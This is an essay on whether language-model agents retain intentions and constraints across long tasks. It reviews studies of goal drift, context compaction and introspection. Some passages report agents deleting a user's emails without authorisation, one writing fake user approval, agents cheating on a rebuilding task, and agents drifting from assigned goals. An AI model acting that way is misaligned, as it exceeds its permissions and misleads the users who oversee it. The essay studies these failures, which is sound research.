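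In one of the workspace experiments, researchers showed a model a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present in the model's internal state. When the researchers swapped the two strategies in that state, the model's choice reversed. This looks more like selecting an option, but the prompt had given the model a reason for its choice. Intentions are most useful when the reasons don't favor either option, as with the two spellings.

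The researchers also asked models to think about one thing while copying an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits, its internal state represented "orange" partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, they found "nine" and then "seven" at successive stages of the computation. A model can therefore represent something that doesn't appear in the words it is producing. However, the instruction stayed in the context throughout, so the model could have reread it at every word. The technique is also limited to concepts that a single token can name, which excludes an intention such as keeping the original spelling in 400 letters.

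### Asking a model whether it meant a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an Anthropic experiment on whether models can notice when they have said a word they didn't mean to say. The researchers gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. They put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply in place of its own answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

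The researchers then repeated the test, but inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's internal state before the forced reply. This made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. They tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the representation only after the forced reply, while the model was reading the question, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect more strongly than the other models tested.

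A model could answer the question by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by consulting the state it had computed before the word appeared. This closely matches the difference between reaching a decision again and retaining one. If the model had relied only on the text, planting "bread" in its earlier state should not have changed its answer, because the text was the same. The result suggests that some models check a reply against something left over from before they gave it.

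Very little is left over, however. The paper describes these "intentions" as the model's earlier predictions of its next word. Predicting is usually different from intending. Bratman's marathon runner, for example, expects to wear down his sneakers but doesn't intend to. For a model's own next word, the two nearly coincide, because the software draws the word from the model's prediction. They differ over longer distances, as when a model predicts the spelling of letter 201 long before it reaches it.

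The experiment is also artificial, because models never encounter inserted representations in training. The researchers used only one or a few wordings of the prompt, and they describe the abilities they found as highly unreliable. In ordinary use, the text and the weights normally determine everything in the earlier state.

### Thinking of a number

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has used the game of twenty questions to argue that a model may not have settled on anything even when it claims to have done so. The model says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well, whereas a person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time.

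Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) based a measurement on this idea in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Each trial began with an instruction to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and a reply confirming that the model had done so. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, running 200 separate trials for each of the ten. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten questions must add up to 1, however it chose the number. For example, if it thinks of 7 in 60 per cent of trials and 3 in the rest, it will say yes to 7 with probability 0.6 and to 3 with probability 0.4.

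For 11 of the 17 models the total was 0.05 or less, so they almost always said no, whichever number the researchers asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating the chance that a guess was right, and a guess at one number out of ten is usually wrong. Three models had totals fairly close to 1, including a version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But that version's total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so it probably wasn't consulting a number it had chosen.

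Even a total of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had kept a number in mind. When the researchers reduced the randomness in GPT-4o's replies, the model said yes to 7 about 90 per cent of the time and its total was 0.985. A model that tends to choose 7 whenever anyone mentions a secret number can produce a total close to 1 by making the same choice afresh each time. Likewise, a model can nearly always pick the original spelling without any memory of the agreement.

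Huang and colleagues also tested a version of twenty questions with a set of 60 objects and up to 250 questions about size, weight and similar properties. A model failed when no object in the set fitted all its answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never completed a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5 per cent of its games. The researchers attribute most of these failures to the lack of a stored object. This is doubtful, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games when they gave it the correct rankings of the objects and reminded it of its object at every step. The number test is better evidence, because a model needs only one comparison to answer correctly.

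### When the model keeps its hidden reasoning

Many models now write out hidden reasoning before they reply, but these reasoning models did not do reliably better in the number test. DeepSeek-R1 had a total of 0.64, but o4-mini's was 0.03. A model could write "I'll choose 4" in its hidden reasoning, where the player can't see it, but this can preserve the choice only if the software supplies that reasoning again at the next turn. Many chat interfaces delete it between turns.

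In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested language models by having them host Hangman, a game in which the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers split the game into several branches. In one, they asked the model for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives, without having given the word away earlier. The researchers played 50 games with each model under each condition.

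| Model | Public conversation only | Hidden reasoning kept | Private note rewritten every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

So the same models, which had nearly always failed, usually passed once they could read what they had written to themselves. The private notes were usually less than 100 tokens long, about a tenth the length of the stored reasoning. Qwen3 32B passed 12 per cent of its games when it could decide whether to update its note, and 92 per cent when the software made it update the note every turn. Four existing memory systems scored between 0 and 14 per cent. Baldelli and colleagues explain that those systems are good at recalling what is already in the conversation, but the secret word never appeared there.

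Written reasoning helped less in another game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B passed only 16 per cent of these games with its reasoning kept, and in many it named the illness. A model can therefore have a record of its choice and still fail to act as the choice requires.

Baldelli and colleagues also argue that no model restricted to the public conversation can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fizz", and the player guesses J. The host should say yes for "jazz" and no for "fizz". But the text is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for each reply are the same, and it cannot reliably be right in both. A larger or newer model has the same problem if it receives only the public text. The researchers also recorded failures in the ordinary chat interfaces for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude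 Sonnet 4.5.

The argument proves a little less than they claim. A model that always chose "jazz" when someone proposed Hangman could answer every question correctly from the public text alone, since it could work out its secret again at each turn. But it cannot keep an unwritten choice that might have gone either way on the same text, such as the choice between two equally good spellings.

### When the model can see its own answer

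A model may treat a choice it has already made differently from other text in its context. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how models revise their answers after receiving advice. The researchers let a model see its first answer in some runs and hid it in others. This comparison is impossible with people, because researchers cannot make a person forget having answered.

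The models tested, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were biased towards their own earlier choices, which made them more confident and less willing to change their minds. Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident in an answer when it can't see that the answer was its own, and 70 per cent confident when it can. It has learned nothing new about the question, but stronger advice is now needed to change its mind. The same models also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, in a way that departs from the standard rules for updating probabilities.

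The bias towards earlier choices provides some stability, but it differs from the habit Bratman describes of leaving a settled question closed. The researchers reopened the question by asking for a second answer, so they measured what happens once reconsideration has begun. A model with no habit of leaving questions closed might still repeat its answer because having chosen that answer makes it look better.

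This could help or harm the historian. If the agent can see that it chose the original spelling, that spelling may look slightly better to it, and a minor complaint may not change its decision. But if the agent gives too much weight to opposing messages, the tired reader's complaint could have more influence than it deserves. It is unclear how far the result applies to the edition, because an opposing message about a factual question is evidence that the answer is wrong, whereas a choice between two equally good spellings involves no factual claim for the reader to contradict.

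### The next line and next week

A language model can plan the next line of a poem without writing the plan down. As it computes each word, it can draw on its internal states from earlier positions in the text, so the state for "rabbit" could still influence the line several words later. The poetry experiments show that an unwritten plan can guide a model's choice of means. But the model receives no new information while writing the line, and nobody suggests a different rhyme, so the experiments don't show whether it would keep to the plan if it had a reason to change.

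Even if the session never ends, an agent has to write down what it plans to do later, at least when the options are equally good. Suppose it writes only, "I've chosen a spelling and will start using it tomorrow." The text and the weights determine its internal state, so that state would be the same whether it had "really" chosen the original spelling or the modern one. If the text favours neither spelling, the choice is not made until the next day, when the software draws the letters of "publick" or "public", despite the agent's announcement. If the text does favour one spelling, the agent may choose it every time, but the announcement will have contributed little to that choice.

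Hidden reasoning doesn't remove this dependence on text, because a choice the agent writes in its reasoning is still written and lasts only while the software keeps it. Writing the choice down isn't enough either, as the games with the hidden illness showed. After writing "We'll keep the original spelling", the agent has to keep working out how to carry out that choice and ruling out options that conflict with it, even after many pages of other work, when goal drift becomes a risk. In a later session, the agent will also need to find the sentence in its notes.

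The historian could test on the first afternoon whether the sentence has any of these effects. Before transcribing a letter, she could make two copies of the conversation that differ only in whether the agreement names the original or the modern spelling, and then ask the agent in each copy to plan the index and choose the software, without mentioning spelling again. If the written agreement functions as an intention, only the agent that agreed to the original spelling should ask how a reader looking for "public" will find "publick", and it should reject a program that the other agent could use.

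## Reconsidering, drifting and forgetting

Suppose the agreement to keep the original spelling guided the agent on the first afternoon. The agent asked how a reader looking for "public" would find "publick", and it rejected a program that modernises spelling. In week five the historian opens letter 180 and finds "public" throughout. The agent had the intention but has stopped acting on it. It could have reconsidered the intention, drifted from it or forgotten it.

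The agent may have reconsidered. In that case, it read the tired reader's complaint, compared the two spellings again and chose the modern one. Bratman's norms about when to reopen a question apply here. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on changes of mind also concerns reconsideration, because the researchers reopened the question themselves.

The agent may instead have drifted. Perhaps letter 150 included a postscript in modern spelling, which the agent copied faithfully. It then let a few modern forms into letter 151, and by letter 180 nearly every word was modern. It never decided anything about spelling, and if the historian had asked, it might have told her that the edition kept the original spelling. Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal without any decision to give it up, and an agent can drift from a side constraint in the same way.

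The third possibility is that the intention was lost when the scaffold compacted the context after letter 179. The summary covered the letters, the glossary and the remaining work, but not spelling.

The historian can first check whether the agreement was in the agent's context at letter 180. If it wasn't, the agent had lost it. If it was, she can look for a passage in which the agent argues for modern spelling. If there is no such passage, drift is the more likely explanation, though an agent may deliberate without writing everything down.

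A session that never received the agreement has nothing to reconsider, so losing an intention is different from failing to resist reconsideration. Even an agent that never reconsidered anything would print "public" after such a summary. If the new session chose modern spelling, the agent's stubbornness could make matters worse, because it would then stick to that choice despite every reason to go back.

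The agent may still have failed earlier, in a different way. Someone who intends to stop at the bookstore, and knows that he goes into automatic pilot on his bicycle, should set up a reminder, such as a bag hung on the handlebars. Likewise, an agent that writes its own summary and intends to keep the old spelling should mention the spelling in the summary. If it doesn't, it has neglected a means to its end, which is also a fault under Bratman's theory, but not a lack of stability.

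Drift violates the demand that an intention control conduct when the time comes. It also violates Broome's requirement that a person act on an intention unless she deliberately repudiates it. Norms about when to reconsider are little help to a drifting agent, because it never asks itself whether to reconsider.

### Running an investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the agent received new prices and a budget and traded stocks. Some stocks suited its goal, and others suited a competing goal, such as profit.

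In one version, the researchers put pressure on the agent to abandon its goal. Over 30 quarters they sent it news of more successful rivals and emails from dissatisfied investors, though no message told it outright to do so. They then compared the share of its budget that it put into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If the pressure reduced the share from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.2.

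All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for an agent meant to reduce emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for one meant to make profits. Scores were much lower when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

Some of this may have been reconsideration. An email arguing that a pension fund needs better returns gives the agent a reason to change its strategy, which makes it a trigger in Bratman's sense. Messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, which suggests that the argument in them mattered. An agent that weighed the argument and changed its strategy would get the same score as one that drifted into buying different stocks, because the score depends only on the trades.

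Another version comes closer to testing a future-directed intention. The agent had to pursue profit at first, as a means, and return to reducing emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. The later step was therefore settled from the start, and the agent had to notice for itself when to switch. In some of these runs it received no emails, so it had no new reason to abandon the plan. GPT-4o mini still drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted at all after 64 quarters, which filled more than 90,000 tokens.

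The agents failed more often by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, almost always went back to buying low-emission stocks. But the longer the first phase had lasted, the more of its polluting stocks it kept, despite instructions to sell them.

The researchers also asked the agents at the end what their goal was. In the runs that combined the planned switch with pressure, GPT-4o mini usually gave an answer that differed from its assigned goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that names the wrong goal may have changed its goal along with its behavior. Or it may have inferred its answer from its recent trades.

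To find out what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instructions and the later trades was not the main cause. They then kept the first phase but replaced the agents' replies with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the more the agents drifted, as if they were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

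If they are right, the same tendency can also look like stability. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its first few moves, much as the historian's agent might copy the spelling of the letters it has finished.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to protect the environment. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal over 30 quarters, with only minor fluctuations.

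The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and had newer models take over, each with that history in its context. The standing instructions still set profit as the goal. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

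When the history also included a planned switch of goals after 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters. Most of the others correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

Unclear instructions explain part of this. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the budget included the stocks it already held. An agent that misunderstands its goal in this way may be faithfully carrying out a slightly different intention.

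The effect also depended on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to sort an emergency room queue with insured patients first, while messages urged them to sort by medical need. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history in this task, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five simulations per experiment for this task, instead of ten. Both tasks offered a choice between two clearly opposed goals, which is rare in real work.

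The result matters for long projects because users may switch models partway through. Suppose the historian uses a cheap model to transcribe letters 100 to 200, and it modernizes some of the spelling. A stronger model that takes over might copy those lapses, even with the agreement still in its context and even if it would have kept the old spelling had it done the work from the start. Testing the stronger model on its own would not reveal this.

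### Whether drift keeps growing

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift levelled off in short conversations instead of growing throughout, as it might if each lapse makes the next one more likely.

They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities departed from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for an agent that keeps to its goal. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the tested model's probability for each possible token divided by GPT-4.1's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the tested model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the tested model gives "public" a probability of 0.9 and "publick" 0.1, and GPT-4.1 does the reverse, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

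In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while new messages asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the other, based on a test called τ-bench, they played customers with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard. The models were small or medium-sized and included two sizes of Llama 3.1. Their divergence from GPT-4.1 went up and down but did not keep rising.

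Dongre and colleagues describe this with a simple equation. If D is the divergence at one turn, the divergence at the next is

D + g(D) + η − δ,

where g(D) is the model's systematic tendency at that level, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. They then fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change from one turn to the next. Where the line crosses zero, at D = −a/b, the divergence on average stays the same. For the smaller Llama model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4.

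The negative slope is weaker evidence of a force pulling the model back than it seems. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed level, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope would be about −1. Several fitted slopes are close to −1, which suggests that drift did not accumulate from turn to turn. But eight turns contain only seven changes, so the fit is very little evidence about a ten-week project. Some of the divergence is probably not drift, because a small model phrases things differently from GPT-4.1 even when it keeps to its goal.

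Reminders usually helped. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns, the average divergence fell by 6 to 12 per cent, and another model rated the replies as better aligned with the goal. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6 but slightly raised it for the larger one, from 14.8 to 15.7. The goal was still in the context in all these conversations, so the reminders did not restore anything the model had lost.

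### The emptied inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her email inbox. A Business Insider headline quotes her as saying, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini." She said the large inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, but her explanation is unconfirmed, because an agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context.

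Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, and could delete emails without further approval by the software. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it. The agent then continued from the summary after a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise deletions.

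The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. This comparison is the best evidence that the missing sentence made a difference, because the mailbox and the summary were the same in both conditions.

The numbers are less precise than 100 separate summaries would give, because the researchers made only 20 and continued from each one five times, with a different phrase each time. The constraint survived in five of the summaries, and so in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those sessions (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37 per cent).

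In another 47 sessions, the agent no longer had the constraint but still deleted nothing. The summary may still have described the task as making suggestions, or the agent may have been cautious for some other reason. Either way, the lack of deletions is not evidence that the agent had retained the instruction.

A summary can also change an agent's plan. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails. It was following the plan it had after the summary, and holding to that plan more firmly could only have led it to delete more.

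The 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder are harder to classify. The constraint was in the agent's context, and in the failures that the researchers describe, the agent did not argue for dropping it. In one case, it wrote its own text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails. These lapses were too sudden to be gradual drift, but they resemble drift because the agent broke the constraint without deciding to give it up.

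### What summaries leave out

To measure loss more generally, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as using metric units and drafting emails without sending them. They inserted each one near the start of 150 long histories, 50 each from chats, tool-using agents and research tasks. They then compacted the histories in several ways, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still there. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with all of them.

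On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints survived, but results ranged from 0 to 98 per cent across methods and histories. The average includes two methods that do not write summaries, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes individual tokens. Both lost nearly all the constraints, and without them the average is about 23 per cent. The best result came from GPT-5.4-mini when its summary instructions included a heading for constraints. It kept 98 per cent of them in research histories but fewer than 7 per cent in chats.

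The chats were an especially hard test, because the researchers had joined about 128 separate conversations to make each one. A model that finds one remark about metric units among so many topics might reasonably assume that the remark no longer applies. The research histories are better evidence, because most were single, continuous tasks. Even in those histories, the models with published weights kept at most a fifth of the constraints.

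Even without compaction, a constraint could have little effect. After each history, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint. The table shows how often it chose the answer that obeyed it. The compaction figures are for summaries that gpt-oss-120b wrote under the instructions with a heading for constraints.

| Type of history | Constraint never given | Constraint near the start of the full history | Same history after compaction | Constraint restated after the summary |
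|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 46% | 65% | 61% | 98% |
| Research | 49% | 71% | 56% | 96% |
| Chat | 51% | 59% | 51% | 95% |

When the constraint was about 100,000 tokens back in the full history, it raised compliance by only 8 to 22 percentage points. The sentence was still in the model's context but had little influence on its answer. A reminder can therefore help either by restoring missing content or by strengthening the influence of content that is still there. If the historian repeats the spelling agreement and the agent returns to "publick", she still won't know whether the agreement was missing or had too little influence.

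Constraints survived more often when users stated them late, repeated them or called them important, though none of this made survival reliable. No method kept more than 29 per cent of 126 constraints that people had written into real software requests. Keeping only the last five turns had preserved almost none of the inserted constraints, but it preserved 17.5 per cent of the real ones because some agents had restated them while they worked.

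Using an intention can therefore help preserve it. Bratman expects an agent to keep working out how to carry out its intentions, and an agent that does this in writing leaves recent copies of them. If the agent mentions the old spelling each time it extends the index, a summary of its recent work is more likely to include that spelling. An intention that the agent holds just as firmly but has not needed for three weeks lacks this protection.

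Explicitly asking for constraints to be preserved also helped. In chats, adding one such instruction raised the share that survived from 1 to 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent for a Qwen model. Wang and colleagues did much better by separating the recording of constraints from summarising. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a list, which the scaffold adds after the summary produced by the usual method. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the constraints survived, and they were obeyed 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

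This method would work better for Yue's instruction than for the historian's agreement. The small model may use the agent's previous message to work out what the user means, but the researchers told it not to extract constraints from it. If the agent writes, "We'll keep the original spelling," and the historian answers, "Good," the list may not include the decision. The historian would have to state the rule herself. Decisions the agent makes alone, such as how to mark an illegible word, would still depend on the summary.

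### Rules that no file contains

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on work that can take hours, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the scaffold compacted their contexts at 160,000 tokens or waited until 380,000. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lower limit and 2 at the higher one. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to early compaction. Its average score for reproducing papers was 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 when compaction came later.

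The researchers attribute the good results to the files the agents were working on. After compaction, an agent can reread the half-finished program and see what is left to do, as the historian's agent can see from the finished letters which spelling to use.

Rules about how to do the work were lost much more often. In the program-rebuilding task, the agent was not allowed to copy the original program or use the internet, and its own version had to be original. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth nearly two and the thirtieth 2.65, although summaries were supposed to include constraints that should persist. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule was unlikely to return.

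| Model | Average number of rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Some of the increase over time may reflect which model wrote the later summaries. The two GPT models left out more rules and, at the lower limits, compacted more often, so they probably wrote many of the late summaries. But the differences between the models are large enough to show that compaction does not cause a fixed amount of loss.

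Files help little with such rules because obeying a prohibition usually leaves no record. Suppose the historian tells the agent not to write to the family that owns the letters without asking her first. If the agent obeys for five weeks, the edition will look the same as it would have without the rule. Although a new session can work out from the files how to spell "publick", it cannot work out that it needs the historian's permission to email the family.

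Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6 per cent of the descriptions of what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of the limits on what the agent could change or do. The overall share kept is much higher than the 17 per cent in the other study partly because more than a third of these constraints described the product itself. They also came from the users' own projects, whereas most of the constraints in the other study were unrelated to the surrounding text.

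When an agent breaks a rule that is missing from its summary, forgetting is not necessarily the cause. Some agents cheated in the program-rebuilding task, but they began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the context. The researchers suggest that cheating may sometimes cause the omission, since an agent that is breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in the summary.

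The study covers only four models, one scaffold and a few tasks of each kind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to provide much evidence. A model judged which rules were missing from the summaries. Its judgements closely matched those of a person who checked 110 summaries, but where they differed, the model had usually counted missing rules as present, so the true losses may be somewhat greater.

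### Whether an accepted instruction is the agent's own intention

These experiments all concern instructions, which begin as someone else's intentions. Yue intended her assistant to wait for confirmation, but the assistant itself may or may not have intended to wait. Arike and colleagues attribute goals to agents to predict their behavior, and deliberately make no claims about their internal states.

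An intention can be a person's own even if someone else proposed it. Suppose the historian tells a new assistant to wear gloves when handling the letters, and the assistant agrees. If he then buys gloves and rules out working where he cannot wear them, he has an intention in Bratman's sense. The agent in the inbox experiment behaved somewhat similarly before compaction. It had a deletion tool, but it worked through much of the mailbox making suggestions and deleted nothing.

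A critic could object that the agent was only obeying a sentence in its context, as a visitor might keep off the grass only while she can see the sign. But a model's own choice between two equally good options also lasts only if it is in the context, so if the objection excluded every intention that depends on text, it would exclude those choices too. A fairer test would compare an instruction from the user with a decision by the agent in the same context. If both shaped the agent's planning in the same way, it would be hard to say why only the decision was an intention.

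Menon and colleagues came close to testing what happens when the instruction disappears. They gave agents the goal of maximising profit and, after 15 quarters, changed the goal in the standing instructions to reducing emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as if they had adopted the original goal as their own. But Qwen3-235B had also copied GPT-4o mini's drift while the correct goal was still in its instructions. A tendency to continue the pattern in the history would explain both results, while commitment to an adopted goal would explain only the first.

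An accepted instruction also differs from an ordinary intention in who may give it up. If the agent has decided to check footnotes in batches of 20, it can reconsider that by itself. A side constraint, as Wang and colleagues define it, remains in force until the user changes or withdraws it or it no longer applies. Even if Yue's assistant had concluded after careful thought that the inbox would be better empty, it would have had no right to start deleting. An agent with good reasons to reconsider such an instruction should ask the user. The spelling agreement is similar because two parties made it.

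An accepted instruction can therefore count as an agent's own intention if it guides what the agent plans and does, but saying "I'll wait" is not enough. The agent that asked for confirmation while deleting emails said the right words, but they did not control what it did. Suppose the historian's agent finds that a footnote needs a date only the family knows. If it has really accepted the rule about the family, it will draft the question and bring it to her.

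## Whether a written record can carry an intention

Suppose the agent put the line "Spelling: original" in a notes file in week one. In the session that starts at letter 201, the agent reads the line and types "publick". The edition stays consistent, but a philosopher could still deny that any intention has lasted from week one to week six.

1. An agent retains an intention only if its past decision itself goes on guiding it.
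2. A new session that reads a note learns only that somebody decided something.
3. Before acting on the note, the session has to decide whether to adopt that decision.
4. The session therefore acts on a new decision of its own, for which the note was only evidence or advice.

If the argument works, better notes won't enable an agent to keep an intention across sessions. A substitute teacher can follow the regular teacher's lesson plan exactly without having kept any intention of his own, and the agent would be in the same position in each new session.

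### How a past decision guides anyone

Step 1 is true by the definition of a retained decision, but it is less demanding than it sounds. Even in a human, the act of deciding is soon over, and some trace of it guides her later. However, the trace has to guide her in the right way. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, holds that someone who acts on a past decision is in rational control when she acts, whereas a lit fuse would bring about the act whatever she thought by then. In Ferrero's account, the decision gives her a reason to set aside the other reasons for and against the act and do what she decided, which saves her from deliberating again. Roughly, she may rely on the decision only if she is warranted in believing that she would reach the same conclusion if she did deliberate again.

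If this is right, the contrast in step 4 between evidence and a retained decision is too sharp, because a person who relies on her own decision already treats it partly as a sign of what she would conclude now. Hinchman, like Bratman, requires less of her, since he thinks she can rationally follow through even if deliberating again would change her mind.

The difference matters for the spelling, because a session that deliberated from scratch might well choose the modern one. Ferrero is doubtful about such ties. He asks why an arbitrary first choice should bind anyone later, when choosing again would be neither impossible nor irrational. He thinks that when an arbitrary choice does last, it does so because of psychological tendencies that may be reasonable to have but are not an exercise of rational control.

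That would be a problem for the historian as much as for the agent, so it gives no special reason to distrust notes. It also seems too pessimistic. A session that reopened the question would again find that neither spelling was better. It would gain nothing by choosing again and might upset a partner who has started a glossary, so it has good reason to keep the earlier choice, even though it can't predict that it would make the same one.

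### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, give the best-known argument that writing can hold part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the information there was just as ready to guide him.

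One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address by reading it. This is step 2 of the argument against records, applied to beliefs. Clark and Chalmers reply that explaining Otto's actions this way takes "one step too many". They argue that because Otto uses the notebook all the time, mentioning it in every explanation of his actions adds as little as mentioning Inga's memory in every explanation of hers. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and they think he is best described as believing the museum is there.

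The historian could adapt her first-afternoon test in the same way, by running two sessions that differ only in one line of the notes file. If one types "publick" and the other "public", the line caused the difference. But a line of advice could have the same effect, so the twins show that writing can guide an agent without showing that the agent is guided by its own decision.

Clark and Chalmers therefore rely on further features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he reads. The information is also there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. A notes file that the scaffold loads into every new context has the first two features. A file in a folder of sixty, which a session might not open, is closer to a guidebook that Otto consults once, and Clark and Chalmers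 would be much less willing to credit him with a standing belief based on that.

Clark and Chalmers consider it debatable whether belief requires past endorsement, since people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. A retained decision does require it. Suppose a stranger changes the spelling instruction in an agent's file to "Spelling: modern". A session that endorses whatever it finds there will use modern spelling as readily as if the agent had chosen it, though the agent never made that decision. Automatic endorsement lets a note work like memory, but it also lets anyone with access to the file plant a false note.

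### Following a note without reopening the question

Otto's case also bears on step 3, the claim that a new session must decide whether to adopt the note, because Otto doesn't decide whether to believe his notebook. Likewise, a shopper who reads "milk" on her own list puts milk in the basket without deciding again whether to buy it. Models can do something similar. In the Hangman games that Baldelli and colleagues ran, models with a private note usually answered from the word in the note instead of choosing a new one. But nothing in those games gave the models a reason to drop the word, so the games don't show how firmly a model would keep to a note under pressure.

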